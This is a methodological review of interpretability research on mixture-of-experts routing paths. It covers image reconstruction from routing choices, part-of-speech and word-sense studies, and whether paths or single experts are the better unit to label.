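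Routing choices can contain a picture because they hold enough information and record where each patch sits. The top-2 vision DNA chooses among 276 pairs of modules, which gives up to 8.1 bits per choice. Over 11 steps and 196 patches, that is at most 2.2 kilobytes, enough for a small, heavily compressed thumbnail. The saved choices also have fixed positions on a 14 by 14 grid, so if bird patches and sky patches take different paths, they already include a rough silhouette of the bird. For text, *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) recovered 91.2% of tokens from expert choices alone.

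Untrained routing also depends on the image, so an obvious control would be to repeat the reconstruction with random weights. If the bird still appears, training did not put it into the paths. If only blurry shapes appear, that would be strong evidence that training made the routing depend on objects.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, give another reason for caution. In Inception-V1, a dense image classifier, they compared the activations for photographs of a class with those for images optimised to represent the same class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations differed about as much as those for photographs of unrelated classes. The DNA method partly avoids this problem because it optimises the choices at nearly every step, not just the final output. But it does not match the hidden states behind those choices, which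 could still be unlike those of any photograph. A minimal check would be to run each finished image through the network and count how many of its patches take their original paths.

### Wrong colours and wrong classes

The reconstructions do not keep the original colours. Yellow peppers come out pink, and a black dog comes out white. Cowsik and colleagues take this as evidence that routing depends on semantic boundaries, not colour.

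A simpler explanation is the regularisation. The random colour change comes from ColorShift, a technique Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Plug-In Inversion*. They note that it gives images unnatural colours, and suspect that it works because it forces the optimisation to find meaningful shapes instead of realistic colours. In every round, the DNA version multiplies each colour channel by a random factor, then shifts it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a typical shift is as large as the whole range. An image that scores well under such changes can have almost any overall colour, whether or not the routers use colour.

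Colour does seem to matter in other results from the same paper. The path at rank 15 collects flat areas of colour, and in a later experiment the paper counts a dog's whiteness as a feature that the routing preserved. But a black dog also came out white, so white may be the method's default for dogs. Recolouring the photographs and counting how many patches change path would test the effect of colour directly, without reconstruction. Training may well have made the routers less sensitive to colour, because it included random changes to brightness, contrast and saturation.

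The classifier labelled the hummingbird correctly, with a score of 0.55, but it labelled the bell pepper "spotlight" (0.48) and the Welsh springer spaniel "papillon" (0.43), a different breed of dog. A person can recognise all three objects, so a picture can look convincing without containing what the classifier needs to label it correctly. Three images are too few to show reliably how often the class is preserved.

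### Rebuilding an object from its boundary

The experiment most relevant to segmentation uses only some of the patches. Cowsik and colleagues group patches that follow the same path through the whole network, such as those along the outline of a hummingbird. They then maximise the routing probabilities for this group T alone, over the first ten steps:

O_S^T = Σₛ Σₜ Σᵢ ρᵢ(s, t), with t running only over the patches in T

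They did this in two ways. In one, the entire image starts as noise. In the other, the patches in T keep their original pixels, and the optimisation can change only the rest.

Without the original pixels, the results have a few general features of the source, such as the whiteness of a dog, the texture of cloth, or a cloudy texture for the sky. Adding some of the original pixels makes the rest of the picture much more detailed. The boundary of the hummingbird is enough to restore the inside of the bird, and part of a shirt is enough to spread its colour over the whole shirt.

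Pixels outside the group can affect the group's routing only through attention, mainly in the backbone and the early steps, where most patches still share modules. The experiment suggests that boundary patches take in information about the bird's interior this way before their paths separate, and that their later routing depends on it.

Cowsik and colleagues write in the main text that the procedure reproduces only the object to which the group belongs: the bird without the sky, the shirt without the dog below it, or the sky without the bird. From this, they hypothesise that routing decisions are largely related to object segmentation. In the captions of the same experiments, however, they write that boundary patches contain information about both object and background, and that the procedure generates the object "and some background". This second description fits segmentation less well,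 and it makes support for the hypothesis depend on how much background one is willing to accept.

Some of the reconstructed features could come from the regularisers. The smoothness penalty is lowest when neighbouring pixels match, so it would spread a shirt's colour outward from the fixed patches even without a routing target. Random waves scaled by one over their frequency look like clouds, so a cloudy texture is poor evidence that the path encodes sky. The feathers inside the hummingbird are harder to explain this way, because a smoothness penalty can't produce them.

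Two controls would separate these causes. The first keeps the same original pixels but replaces the routing targets with those from a different image. The second uses a random group of patches of the same size. If the bird's boundary restores much more of the bird than either control, the effect comes from the routing of those particular patches. Starting from several different noise images would also help. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron that seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads until a more varied set of optimised images showed that it responded mainly to fur.

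### Putting a number on segmentation

A quantitative test would use photographs in which people have outlined the objects. The simplest score is the Jaccard similarity, used earlier for sets of experts, between the patches on a path and the patches on an object. This works badly if the bird's patches are split among ten paths, because each path then scores low even if none of them extends into the background. A better method is to take pairs of patches from one image and check whether pairs on the same object share a path more often than pairs on different objects.

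Researchers already do this for the hidden states of dense networks. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) shows that a small classifier can reliably tell whether two patches belong to the same object from their hidden states. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that this signal decays roughly exponentially with the distance between the patches, down to a floor above zero.

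Distance would distort a score for paths as well. Neighbouring patches usually belong to the same object, and they also look alike, which makes them more likely to share a path. In this invented example, objects have no effect on routing:

| Distance | Same object | Of these, same path | Different objects | Of these, same path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 patch | 900 pairs | 270 (30%) | 100 pairs | 30 (30%) |
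| 8 patches | 300 pairs | 15 (5%) | 700 pairs | 35 (5%) |
| Both | 1,200 pairs | 285 (24%) | 800 pairs | 65 (8%) |

Belonging to the same object makes no difference at either distance, but in the bottom row it appears to triple the chance of sharing a path. The test therefore has to compare pairs at equal distances, and ideally with similar pixels.

The result also needs to be compared with a dense network. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, found that transformers trained without labels represent object outlines clearly, and more clearly than transformers trained on class labels. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that attention maps overlap with true outlines by 45.9% without label training and 27.3% with it. The DNA was also trained on class labels. However, *Teaching Matters* (2022), which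 scores attention maps at every layer, finds that label-trained networks fall far behind only in the later layers. If DNA paths follow objects no better than the attention maps of a dense ViT-Small, routing makes existing segmentation easier to read but doesn't add any.

No published study appears to have made these measurements for whole paths. The closest work, *MEOX* (2026), studies single experts in a network for satellite images. It measures how strongly a patch's position is related to its expert, using normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. The score was only slightly higher than that from a shuffle that keeps each expert's share of the patches, so the router was not simply dividing the picture into fixed zones. The shuffle would matter even more for paths, because mutual information comes out too high when there are many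 categories with few patches in each.

Similar numbers could replace the galleries' captions. Tangtartharakul and Storrs used 66 properties derived from human judgements, such as "animal-related" and "metallic", to predict which images the router would score highly for each expert. In their four-expert model, the properties explained 42 to 54% of the variation in the router's scores, but only 13 to 20% of the variation in how strongly the experts responded. The division between living and non-living things was stable across ten networks of each size, trained from different random starts. A path for brass instruments would be more convincing if it also reappeared in a second training run.

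## Reading the paths of words

A researcher can make sense of a gallery of patches with edges at a glance, but a list of 60 full stops doesn't show how they differ from all the others. Reading the paths of words therefore usually requires the surrounding text as well. Text also has advantages, since tokens have exact identities that a program can count, and linguists have already sorted words into categories.

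### What the first router separates

Cowsik and colleagues ran two short passages through their top-1 language DNA and looked at which of 36 modules its first router, which comes after the two backbone blocks, chose for each token. One passage comes from Wikipedia's article on neural networks. The other, which the researchers wrote, repeats the question "dinner?" dozens of times, with an occasional "breakfast" or "lunch" and deliberate misspellings such as "Dinnar" and "breakslow".

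| Module | Wikipedia passage | Dinner passage |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Words for neural concepts | Breakfast, lunch, dinner |
| 27 | Punctuation | Punctuation |
| 29 | Pieces of words | Pieces of words |
| 1 | Plural nouns | |
| 10 | Variants of verbs | |
| 25 and 30 | Related prepositions | |

These groups are better evidence of learning than groups of near-identical image patches would be. In an untrained language model, each token in the vocabulary has a random vector, so "lunch" is no closer to "dinner" than to "seventeen", and only training can bring "lunch" and "dinner" together. However, the learning may have happened in the vectors rather than in the router. Training gives related words similar vectors, and even a random router usually sends similar vectors to the same module. Replacing only the trained model's first router with a random one would show how much the router itself contributes.

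Module 9 is harder to label than the other two modules the passages share. "Related words" fits each passage separately, but neurons and meals have little to do with each other. Both passages repeat their main nouns many times, so the module might take nouns that are central to the topic or any words that the passage repeats. A passage that uses each noun only once would help separate these possibilities.

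### Full paths, from common to rare

The first router makes only one of 22 choices. For whole paths, Cowsik and colleagues list tokens from the FineWeb-Edu validation set that took the same route through all 22 steps:

| Path rank | What the tokens have in common, according to the paper |
|---|---|
| 2 | They end sentences |
| 8 | They relate actions to their targets or contexts |
| 64 | They concern human endeavours |
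| 16,384 | They are adverbs |

Another common path carries forms of the verb "to be".

The first and last labels are easy to check, because a program can find sentence endings and adverbs. The middle two are so broad that many lists of words would fit them, and "human endeavours" would cover much of the vocabulary of an educational website. The lists are also short for paths this common. If the slope of −1.2 holds over the whole range, the path at rank 64 has nearly 80,000 tokens, but the paper's figures show at most a hundred or so.

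Cowsik and colleagues interpret the path at rank 2 as "sentence-level attention". If full stops travel through the same modules, each one can attend to the full stops before it. If each has already gathered information about its own sentence, the model can then relate whole sentences to one another.

This reading is plausible, but a shared path doesn't establish it. Tokens on other paths can visit the same module at the same step, and the full stops can attend to those tokens too. One could check this from the existing log by counting all the tokens in the module at each step of the path and working out what share of them end sentences.

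### Common words on rare paths

Some rare paths have a theme, like the adverbs at rank 16,384, but Cowsik and colleagues also found ordinary, frequent words on the paths at ranks 1,024, 32,768 and 65,536, where one would expect rare or technical words. They hypothesize that context puts these words there. If so, a common word on a rare path would carry information specific to its sentence, beyond its usual meaning. They leave the question to future work with larger models.

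A less interesting explanation is that many rare paths have no stable content. The path at rank 65,536 has only 19 tokens. If half of all running text is common words, 19 tokens picked at random will include about nine or ten of them. The path's rank is also uncertain, because a count of 19 varies randomly by about 4 in either direction. With a slope of −1.2, that could put the path anywhere from about rank 56,000 to rank 80,000.

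Near-ties in the routers could produce many such paths. If small differences in the hidden state create a 3% chance at each of the 22 steps that the router sends a common word to a different module, the word will leave its usual path 49% of the time (1 − 0.97²²). These departures happen at different steps and lead to different modules, so they scatter over many rare paths. Common words would dominate these paths because they occur so often.

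A common word might also take an unusual path because of its position in the text. *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers* (Bershatsky and Oseledets, 2025) presents evidence that a token's position plays a crucial role in MoE routing.

The explanations make different predictions. If context is responsible, the word should take the same rare path in similar sentences from new text. If near-ties are responsible, the rare path should differ from the word's usual path at one step, or from one step onwards, and the router's two highest probabilities at that step should be almost equal. If position is responsible, the word should take the rare path only at certain distances from the start of the text. Cowsik and colleagues report none of these checks, so their hypothesis is possible but no better supported than the others.

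A rare path differs from a route for rare words, since a technical term that occurs five times in the sample can take a path that thousands of other nouns also use. Dense models apparently have no special routes for rare words either. In *No Clustering, No Routing*, Liu (2025) found that attention patterns for rare and common tokens were nearly the same.

### Word clouds from an MoE model

Gu and colleagues drew word clouds of the most frequent tokens on some of the expert paths in their MoE models. Some paths mostly carry punctuation, while others carry people's names, verbs of speech such as "said" and "explained", expressions of time, or function words. The pattern appears in both the standard model and their new variant with shared routers, so it doesn't depend on sharing routers. They say that sharing routers makes the groups within each path more concentrated, but they give no figure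 for this.

The speech verbs are the most interesting of these groups because "said" and "explained" are different tokens with a similar role, so grouping tokens by identity would never put them together. But a word cloud can exaggerate such a theme. If "said" accounts for 95% of a path and nine other verbs share the remaining 5%, the cloud still displays ten speech verbs. It also leaves out the sentences the words came from, so it can't show whether every "said" takes the path or only those that follow a quotation.

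The word clouds that Gu and colleagues show must come from the minority of paths with enough tokens to fill one. Most tokens in their standard model took a path that no other token took, and a word cloud of one token can't show a theme. The paths shown therefore can't be typical, although Gu and colleagues describe them as representative.

### Predicting part of speech from the path

An earlier study, *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (Antoine, Béchet and Langlais, 2024), measured how well a token's path reveals its part of speech, such as noun, verb or punctuation. The researchers ran 5,000 English sentences from OntoNotes, a collection of text with human grammatical labels, through six MoE models. Mixtral's tokeniser splits these sentences into 116,379 tokens. When a word is split into several tokens, each token gets the whole word's label, so the "human"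 and "ities" of "humanities" both count as nouns.

The researchers recorded which experts each token used at every layer. Mixtral uses two experts in each of its 32 layers, so each token gets a list of 64 numbers. They then trained a small neural network to predict one of 15 parts of speech from this list alone, using two thirds of the tokens for training and the rest for testing. They repeated the test with only the highest-scoring expert at each layer.

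| Model | Experts used per layer | Accuracy, all selected experts | Accuracy, top expert only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 6 of 64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Dropping all but the top expert lowers the score by at most three points. This gives some support for recording only top-1 paths, at least when studying broad grammatical categories.

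The scores may understate how much information the paths contain. The classifier received expert numbers as quantities, which made expert 7 look closer to expert 8 than to expert 1, although the numbering is arbitrary. A separate yes-or-no input for each expert would avoid this.

For comparison, Antoine and colleagues tried a simple rule that ignores context and gives every word its most common part of speech. If "play" is usually a verb, the rule always labels it a verb. It is right 91% of the time, more often than any of the path classifiers. Antoine and colleagues point out that the classifiers have a harder task, because they aren't given the word. The classifiers' scores still show that paths carry a lot of information about part of speech.

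These scores don't show that routers respond to grammar itself. A path that only identified the word would let a good classifier reach about 91%, so even the best score could come entirely from word identity. This is a realistic possibility, because Nuriyev and Kulp found that expert choices can identify most tokens. A score below 91% doesn't prove that the paths ignore context either, because a path might lose some information about the word and gain some about its role in the sentence.

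Words with more than one part of speech would show whether the path adds information that the word alone doesn't give. Suppose "record" occurs 100 times in the test data, 70 times as a noun and 30 times as a verb. The simple rule, which always picks a word's most common part of speech, gets 70 right. If a classifier given both the word and its path gets 90 right, the path must contain information about how the sentence uses the word. Across the whole test set, adding the path would have to raise accuracy above the simple rule's 91%.

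The division into training and test data also makes the scores hard to interpret. Antoine and colleagues divided the data by token, so pieces of one word can end up in both sets. If a test token belongs to a two-piece word, there is a two-in-three chance that the other piece, with the same label, was in the training data. This inflates the score if the two pieces take similar paths. Repeated words are probably a bigger problem. Occurrences of "the" are in both sets, and a classifier can learn the usual paths of "the" without learning anything about determiners. Dividing the data by sentence would fix the first problem. Fixing the second would require testing on words that were kept out of the training data entirely.

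The study does not test an untrained model. A randomly initialised MoE would also tend to send repeated words along similar paths, which should be enough to predict many parts of speech. Without a score for such a model, it is unclear how much of the 0.75 to 0.89 comes from training.

Two further results fit the view that word identity accounts for much of the classifiers' accuracy. In DBRX, DeepSeek-MoE and Phi-3.5-MoE, removing the early layers from the path hurt accuracy more than removing the late ones, and early hidden states are closest to the token's own vector. The classifiers also tended to confuse adjectives and adverbs with nouns and verbs. This could mean that these words take similar paths, but it could also be because nouns and verbs are large classes in English, and a classifier is more often right if it guesses a large class when uncertain.

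### The same word in different senses

An experiment can separate word identity from context by holding the word fixed and changing the sentence around it. Earlier MoE research suggested that context has little effect on routing, and the developers of OpenMoE, a set of open models from 2024, concluded that routing is "context-independent". *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas, 2024) traced routing for pairs of texts with known similarity and found that it was markedly less sensitive to context in decoder layers, which generate text, than in encoder layers, which read the input.

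Later work finds that the answer depends on depth. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) compares the experts that gpt-oss-20b uses for the word "apple" in everyday text and in text about programming. The two sets overlap heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. The paper suggests that OpenMoE behaved differently because it was undertrained. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for generated code, where token identity dominates near the input but not in the middle layers. In the diagram by Ye and colleagues, the colons also took visibly different routes in each of their three uses.

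But single examples can mislead. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) follows "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". The two sets of experts have a Jaccard similarity of only 14.3% at the first step, which the paper takes as proof that routing is "genuinely semantic". But it does not compare "bank" in two sentences about rivers. If the experts overlapped just as little there, the difference in meaning would not explain the result.

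Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) make that comparison in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*. They used about 1,000 pairs of sentences from Words-in-Context, a dataset in which both sentences of a pair contain the same word. The word has the same meaning in some pairs and different meanings in others. For each sentence, they asked each model to define the word in context and started the model's answer with a sentence that ends in the word. They then counted how many experts the two runs for a pair shared at each layer.

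Models with few experts share some by chance. If a layer has N experts and uses k per token, two random selections have k²/N experts in common on average. That is 0.25 for DeepSeek-R1, which uses 8 of 256, and 0.5 for Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8. The study corrects for this:

score = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (k − expected overlap)

Two runs of DeepSeek-R1 that share five of eight experts score (5 − 0.25) / (8 − 0.25) ≈ 0.61. A score of 0 means the overlap expected by chance, and 1 means identical sets.

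In all three models, overlap was higher when the word kept its meaning. The paper gives the result of a t-test for each model, which one can convert into a difference in standard deviations. The last two columns assume that half of the pairs are of each type. The final column also assumes bell-shaped scores, and shows how often a random same-meaning pair would overlap more than a random different-meaning pair:

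| Model | t | Difference in standard deviations | Same-meaning pair overlaps more |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.1 | 0.77 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 11.1 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.82 | 0.49 | 64% |

The last column would be 50% if there were no effect. The effect is therefore real and moderately large, but the senses do not divide cleanly. The effect was strongest in the middle layers of all three models.

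Olson and colleagues suggest that this kind of specialisation appears as models get larger. Three models are too few to show this, and DeepSeek-R1 differs from the Mixtral models in its number of experts and its training as well as its size, as they acknowledge. It is also only slightly ahead of Mixtral-8x22B on these figures.

Two features of the test limit how far its results apply to ordinary reading. The prompt asks for a definition, which may make meaning more prominent in the hidden state than it would be in running text. Sentences that use a word in the same sense also tend to be about similar topics, so the routers might be responding to topic rather than to the word's sense. The published version of the study, *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025), adds a second test that keeps the context fixed and replaces the word with a similar or a dissimilar one.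 This test also provides statistically significant evidence that routing depends on meaning.

Ye and colleagues note that the hidden states of a trained model encode syntax and meaning, so it is unsurprising that routing responds somewhat to context. The Words-in-Context result suggests that this information reaches the routing choices, but it doesn't show that each expert has a meaning of its own.

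Small differences at each layer can add up over a whole path. Suppose two occurrences of a word pick the same top expert 80% of the time if they share a sense and 75% of the time if they don't, independently at each of 20 layers. They would then share the whole path 1.2% of the time if they have the same sense and 0.3% of the time if they don't, a nearly fourfold difference. Because even occurrences with the same sense would rarely share a path, a single path could contain mostly one sense of the word and still include only a small part of the word's uses.

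### How to label a path

No study of word paths so far has used a full procedure for deciding what a path is about. The following four steps would cover the main weaknesses of the existing lists and word clouds:

1. **Set a minimum count.** If 80% of the tokens on a path fit a label, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 100 tokens and 18 with 19 tokens. A minimum of 100 tokens, from many different documents, is a reasonable choice.
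2. **Write the label on one set of documents and test it on another.** The label should be a rule that someone else can apply, such as "punctuation that ends a sentence". Dividing by document keeps repeated phrases from one text out of both sets.
3. **Have people rate the tokens blind.** Raters see each token in its sentence, with tokens from the path mixed among random ones, and decide whether the label fits without knowing which are which.
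4. **Compare the path with grouping by token identity.** For each token on the path, pick another occurrence of the same token at random from elsewhere in the text, and have the raters judge these too.

The first step rules out most paths in a large MoE model. A path needs 99 repeats to reach the minimum of 100 tokens, and the sample from the standard model of Gu and colleagues contains only 916,292 repeats. At most 9,255 paths can therefore reach the minimum, and together they can hold no more than 13% of all tokens. With shared routers, the limit is about 29%. Describing more of the text requires collecting far more tokens or comparing paths over fewer layers.

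Researchers can use raters' answers to calculate both the share of tokens on the path that fit the label and the share of all fitting tokens in the text that take the path. If 95% of the tokens on a path end sentences, but only 4% of sentence endings take that path, then the label "sentence endings" is accurate but incomplete, and the researcher still has to find out how those sentence endings differ from the rest.

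The last step shows whether the path depends on anything beyond the word itself. For example, a path of colons might have the label "type annotations in Python". If the label fits 90% of the colons on the path and 30% of randomly chosen colons, the path separates one use of the colon from the others. If it fits 90% of both, the text simply contains a lot of Python, and "colons" would be as good a label. For a path of speech verbs, the label would probably fit random occurrences of "said" and "explained" almost as well as those on the path. The path would still be interesting because it groups different verbs, but it would not be evidence that the routers use context.

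## Whether to interpret the path or the single expert

A researcher labeling the parts of an MoE model could label single experts instead of paths, since there are far fewer experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts each, or 6,144 in total, and a language model could describe every one in a short time. Researchers disagree about whether such descriptions would be accurate.

Ye and colleagues hold that single experts are polysemantic, meaning each responds to several unrelated kinds of input, while paths are monosemantic, meaning each receives one kind. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, report that a one-sentence label fits most single experts well. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, agree that experts are polysemantic but still interpret them singly, describing each as a list of narrow, mostly unrelated features.

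### Splitting the hidden state in two

The case for interpreting paths starts from the fact that most of the hidden state has no effect on the choice of expert at a given layer. The router's matrix R has one row per expert and turns the hidden state h into scores. In gpt-oss-20b, R has 32 rows and h has 2,880 numbers, and any change to h at right angles to all 32 rows leaves every score the same.

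Ye and colleagues separate the two parts with the singular value decomposition, a standard way of factorising a matrix:

R = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V that belong to non-zero singular values are perpendicular unit vectors. Together they span all the directions that affect the scores. Projecting h onto them gives the router-visible part, and the remainder is the router-blind part:

h_vis = VVᵀh

h_blind = h − h_vis

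It follows that R·h_blind = 0. For example, if two experts have the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), a token with h = (3, 2, 1) gets scores of 4 and 2. Its visible part, (2, 2, 2), gives the same scores, and its blind part, (1, 0, −1), gives 0 for both experts.

The split is exact and has no settings to tune. It is very uneven because the visible part can have at most as many dimensions as the layer has experts, which is 32 of 2,880 (1.1%) in gpt-oss-20b and 128 of 2,048 (6.3%) in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The split also applies to only one layer. The chosen experts process both parts, and the next router uses different directions, so what is invisible to the router at layer 8 can determine the route at layer 9.

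### What the two parts predict

Ye and colleagues applied the split to six MoE models with 7 to 106 billion parameters, using about 2 million tokens. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a token's top expert from one part of its hidden state:

| Part of the hidden state | Accuracy for the current layer | Accuracy for the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible | about 99% | about 35% |
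| Router-blind | about 67% | about 65 to 75% |

They interpret the visible part as a control signal that selects the expert and is then no longer relevant. The blind part, in their view, carries content, which the experts turn into the next control signal.

The visible part determines the scores exactly, so the 99% is more a check on the method than a finding. The 67% is consistent with the split because the blind part correlates with the visible part, even though it cannot influence the current choice.

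The figures for the next layer are harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues describe 35% accuracy as almost no information, yet guessing at random among 32 to 128 experts would be right only 1 to 3% of the time. The blind part has 15 to 89 times as many dimensions in the two models above, so a probe trained on it has many more inputs to use. The blind part can also reach the next router through the skip connection without any expert transforming it, so the probes don't show that experts prepare the next control signal.

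A similar problem affects the claim that the control signal "rotates" from layer to layer. The blind parts at neighbouring layers have a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.90 through most of the network, while the visible parts are much less similar. But even if the hidden state did not change between two layers, the visible parts would have low similarity if the two routers read unrelated random directions. Their average cosine similarity would equal their share of the dimensions, which is about 0.01 in gpt-oss-20b. Trained routers probably overlap more than random ones, but low similarity could still mean only that each router reads different directions, whether or not the signal changes. Ye and colleagues do not report results for an untrained model or a random subspace of the same size, either of which would give a baseline.

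### From coarse choices to narrow categories

The rest of the argument needs only the weaker claim that routers at different layers use different information. One choice among 32 experts carries at most 5 bits, so each expert must handle a wide range of tokens. Ye and colleagues add that routers use even less of the hidden state than they could. Router weights tend to be largest on the coordinates with the largest values. A probe given only the largest 2% of coordinates predicts the top expert 31 to 78% of the time, compared with 1 to 6% for a random 2%.

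Several coarse routing choices can together pick out a narrow category if each divides the tokens in a different way. Suppose one layer has an expert for punctuation, a later layer has one for tokens near digits, and a third has one for tokens in ordinary prose. None of these experts specializes in clock times, and each receives many other tokens, but a token routed to all three is quite likely to be the colon in "09:30".

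This could well be how paths work, but part of the result is guaranteed by definition. The tokens on a path are those that all of its experts have in common, so a path can never be broader than any expert on it. With 10 million tokens and 32 experts, the average expert in gpt-oss-20b is the top choice for 312,500 tokens at its layer, while a path over nine layers may have only ten tokens. Small groups look consistent more easily than large ones, even when the division is arbitrary, and a group of one token is always consistent. Showing that paths are the better unit therefore requires showing that they do better than other ways of dividing the tokens into equally small groups.

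### Colons and words in three languages

The best-known example is the 500 colons in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took clearly different routes in type annotations, before lists and in times of day. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) compared the three uses at 32 of the model's 48 layers and found different experts at 26 of those, as part of *What MoE Routing Controls*, a study on forcing tokens onto chosen paths.

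However, Ye and colleagues had several language models write the examples, and the samples in their appendix differ in more than the function of the colon. The type annotations are in lines of code, the introductory colons in office notices, and the time separators in meeting reminders and server logs. The routers may therefore be separating kinds of text, such as code and prose, rather than uses of the colon. A better test would put all three uses in one document, such as a Python file with a type annotation, a comment that introduces a list, and a line that prints "09:30".

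The evidence from gpt-oss-20b is stronger on this point. Ye and colleagues grouped about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish web text by their top-1 path through layers 8 to 16. One path contains "Exhibition", "Showcase" and the Chinese 展览 (exhibition), and another contains "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. A third contains "cholesterol", "sugar", 血脂 (blood lipids) and the Spanish "grasa" (fat), and a fourth contains "Adidas", "McDonald" and 联想 (Lenovo).

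Token identity cannot explain these groups, because each one contains different words, in both Latin and Chinese script. As with "lunch" and "dinner" earlier, training must have grouped these words by changing either the router or the hidden states it receives.

It is less certain how typical these groups are. Ye and colleagues call them representative of thousands of similar groups, but they don't report, in the main text or the appendices, a rule for selecting them or how many groups made no sense. Thousands of groups could also be a small part of the text. For example, five thousand paths with 20 tokens each would cover 1% of the sample.

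Related tokens also don't always share a whole path. Athmaram and colleagues found that tokens in religious contexts agree on an expert 47% of the time at each layer, compared with 19% for generic tokens. But if the layers were independent, only about 0.1% of the religious tokens would use the most common expert at all nine layers of a band (0.47⁹). Their "religion path" combines the most popular expert at each layer, and perhaps no single token follows all of it.

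Whether concepts have distinct routes may also depend on the model. In the same study, each of six concepts had its own consensus route in the two models that use eight experts per token. In Qwen1.5-MoE, which uses four, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which uses six, several concepts shared a route. Athmaram and colleagues present this link with the number of experts as a correlation, since the models differ in many other ways. DeepSeek-V2-Lite is also one of the six models in which Ye and colleagues found their split between control and content, so that split does not guarantee separate routes for separate concepts.

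### Interpretable clusters of a single word

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the groups really come from the router-visible part. They could not use paths for this, because the router-blind part doesn't produce any. Instead, they divided the hidden states at each layer into 32 clusters with k-means, to match the number of experts, and grouped the tokens that fell into the same clusters at all nine layers. They did this separately for the visible part, the blind part and the whole hidden state, sampled 100 groups from each, and had an automated scorer reject those without a recognisable theme. For the groups that passed, they counted the distinct tokens in a sample of ten:

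| Clusters based on | Share rated interpretable | Distinct tokens per ten |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible part | at least 95% | 4.3 |
| Router-blind part | at least 95% | 1.1 |
| Whole hidden state | at least 95% | 1.4 |

The ratings don't help us choose between the three, because almost everything passes. Ten occurrences of "the" make an interpretable group, and the blind part mostly produces groups like that. The case for the visible part therefore rests on the last column. A group with four or five different words needs some connection other than a repeated word, and the scorer usually found one.

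In the experiment, the visible clusters were about as interpretable as those of the full hidden state, but more varied. The abstract calls them "substantially more monosemantic", which isn't quite what the experiment measured.

Variety is useful only in combination with the rating, since ten random tokens would be even more varied. The count also uses token numbers, and most tokenisers give different numbers to "overseas", "Overseas" and the same word after a space, so some of the 4.3 may be one word in several forms. Ignoring case and spacing in the count would be a simple correction.

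The size of the visible part also matters. It has 32 dimensions in this model, while the blind part has 2,848. Any small slice of the hidden state loses detail, and a slice that no longer separates "exhibition" from "showcase" will cluster them together. A random 32-dimensional slice might therefore also give more than 1.4 distinct tokens, and if it gave 4, the result would have little to do with the router. Without testing a random slice, the experiment shows that the visible part groups different words by theme, but not that it does so because it controls routing.

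The same count for real paths would also be useful, because the clusters only imitate them. Ye and colleagues don't report the number of distinct tokens per path or for a single expert.

### One label per expert

Herbst and colleagues view single experts more favourably. They first studied neurons, the individual values inside an expert or an ordinary MLP. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a feature of LaTeX code, they looked for the neurons that best predict whether a token has the concept. In MoE models, a single neuron was often nearly enough, while dense models usually needed several. The gap was wider in models that activate a smaller share of their experts.

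The comparison somewhat favours MoE models because Herbst and colleagues took the best result over every layer and, in MoE models, over every expert. OLMoE has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers, or 1,024 in total, whereas a dense model has only one MLP per layer. Searching more candidates tends to raise the best score, even if the typical expert is no cleaner than a dense model's MLP.

They then labelled whole experts in 14 layers of three models: OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which it changed a hidden state the most, measured as the size of its output times its routing weight. A language model received these passages, along with the next tokens that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence label. A second language model then used the label to sort 20 new passages, ten in which the expert was active and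 ten in which other experts were.

The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of selected passages that are correct) and recall (the share of correct passages that the scorer selects). Most experts scored above 0.8. The labels are narrow:

- An early OLMoE expert handles chemical and biological suffixes such as "-amine" and "-ase".
- An expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX.
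- A Qwen3 expert responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks, rather than in broad fields such as biology or in simply detecting particular tokens. They do not claim that experts are entirely monosemantic.

That reservation matters a lot, because labels this narrow cannot cover most of what experts do. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128 experts for each token, so the average expert processes 6.25% of all tokens. Mentions of Iranian districts make up far less than that of ordinary text. In OLMoE the average is 12.5%, far more than the share of closing LaTeX brackets. Tokens are spread unevenly across experts, so a few experts may be this specialised, but they can't all be. The labels describe the passages in which an expert has its largest effect, and those may be a small part of the text it processes.

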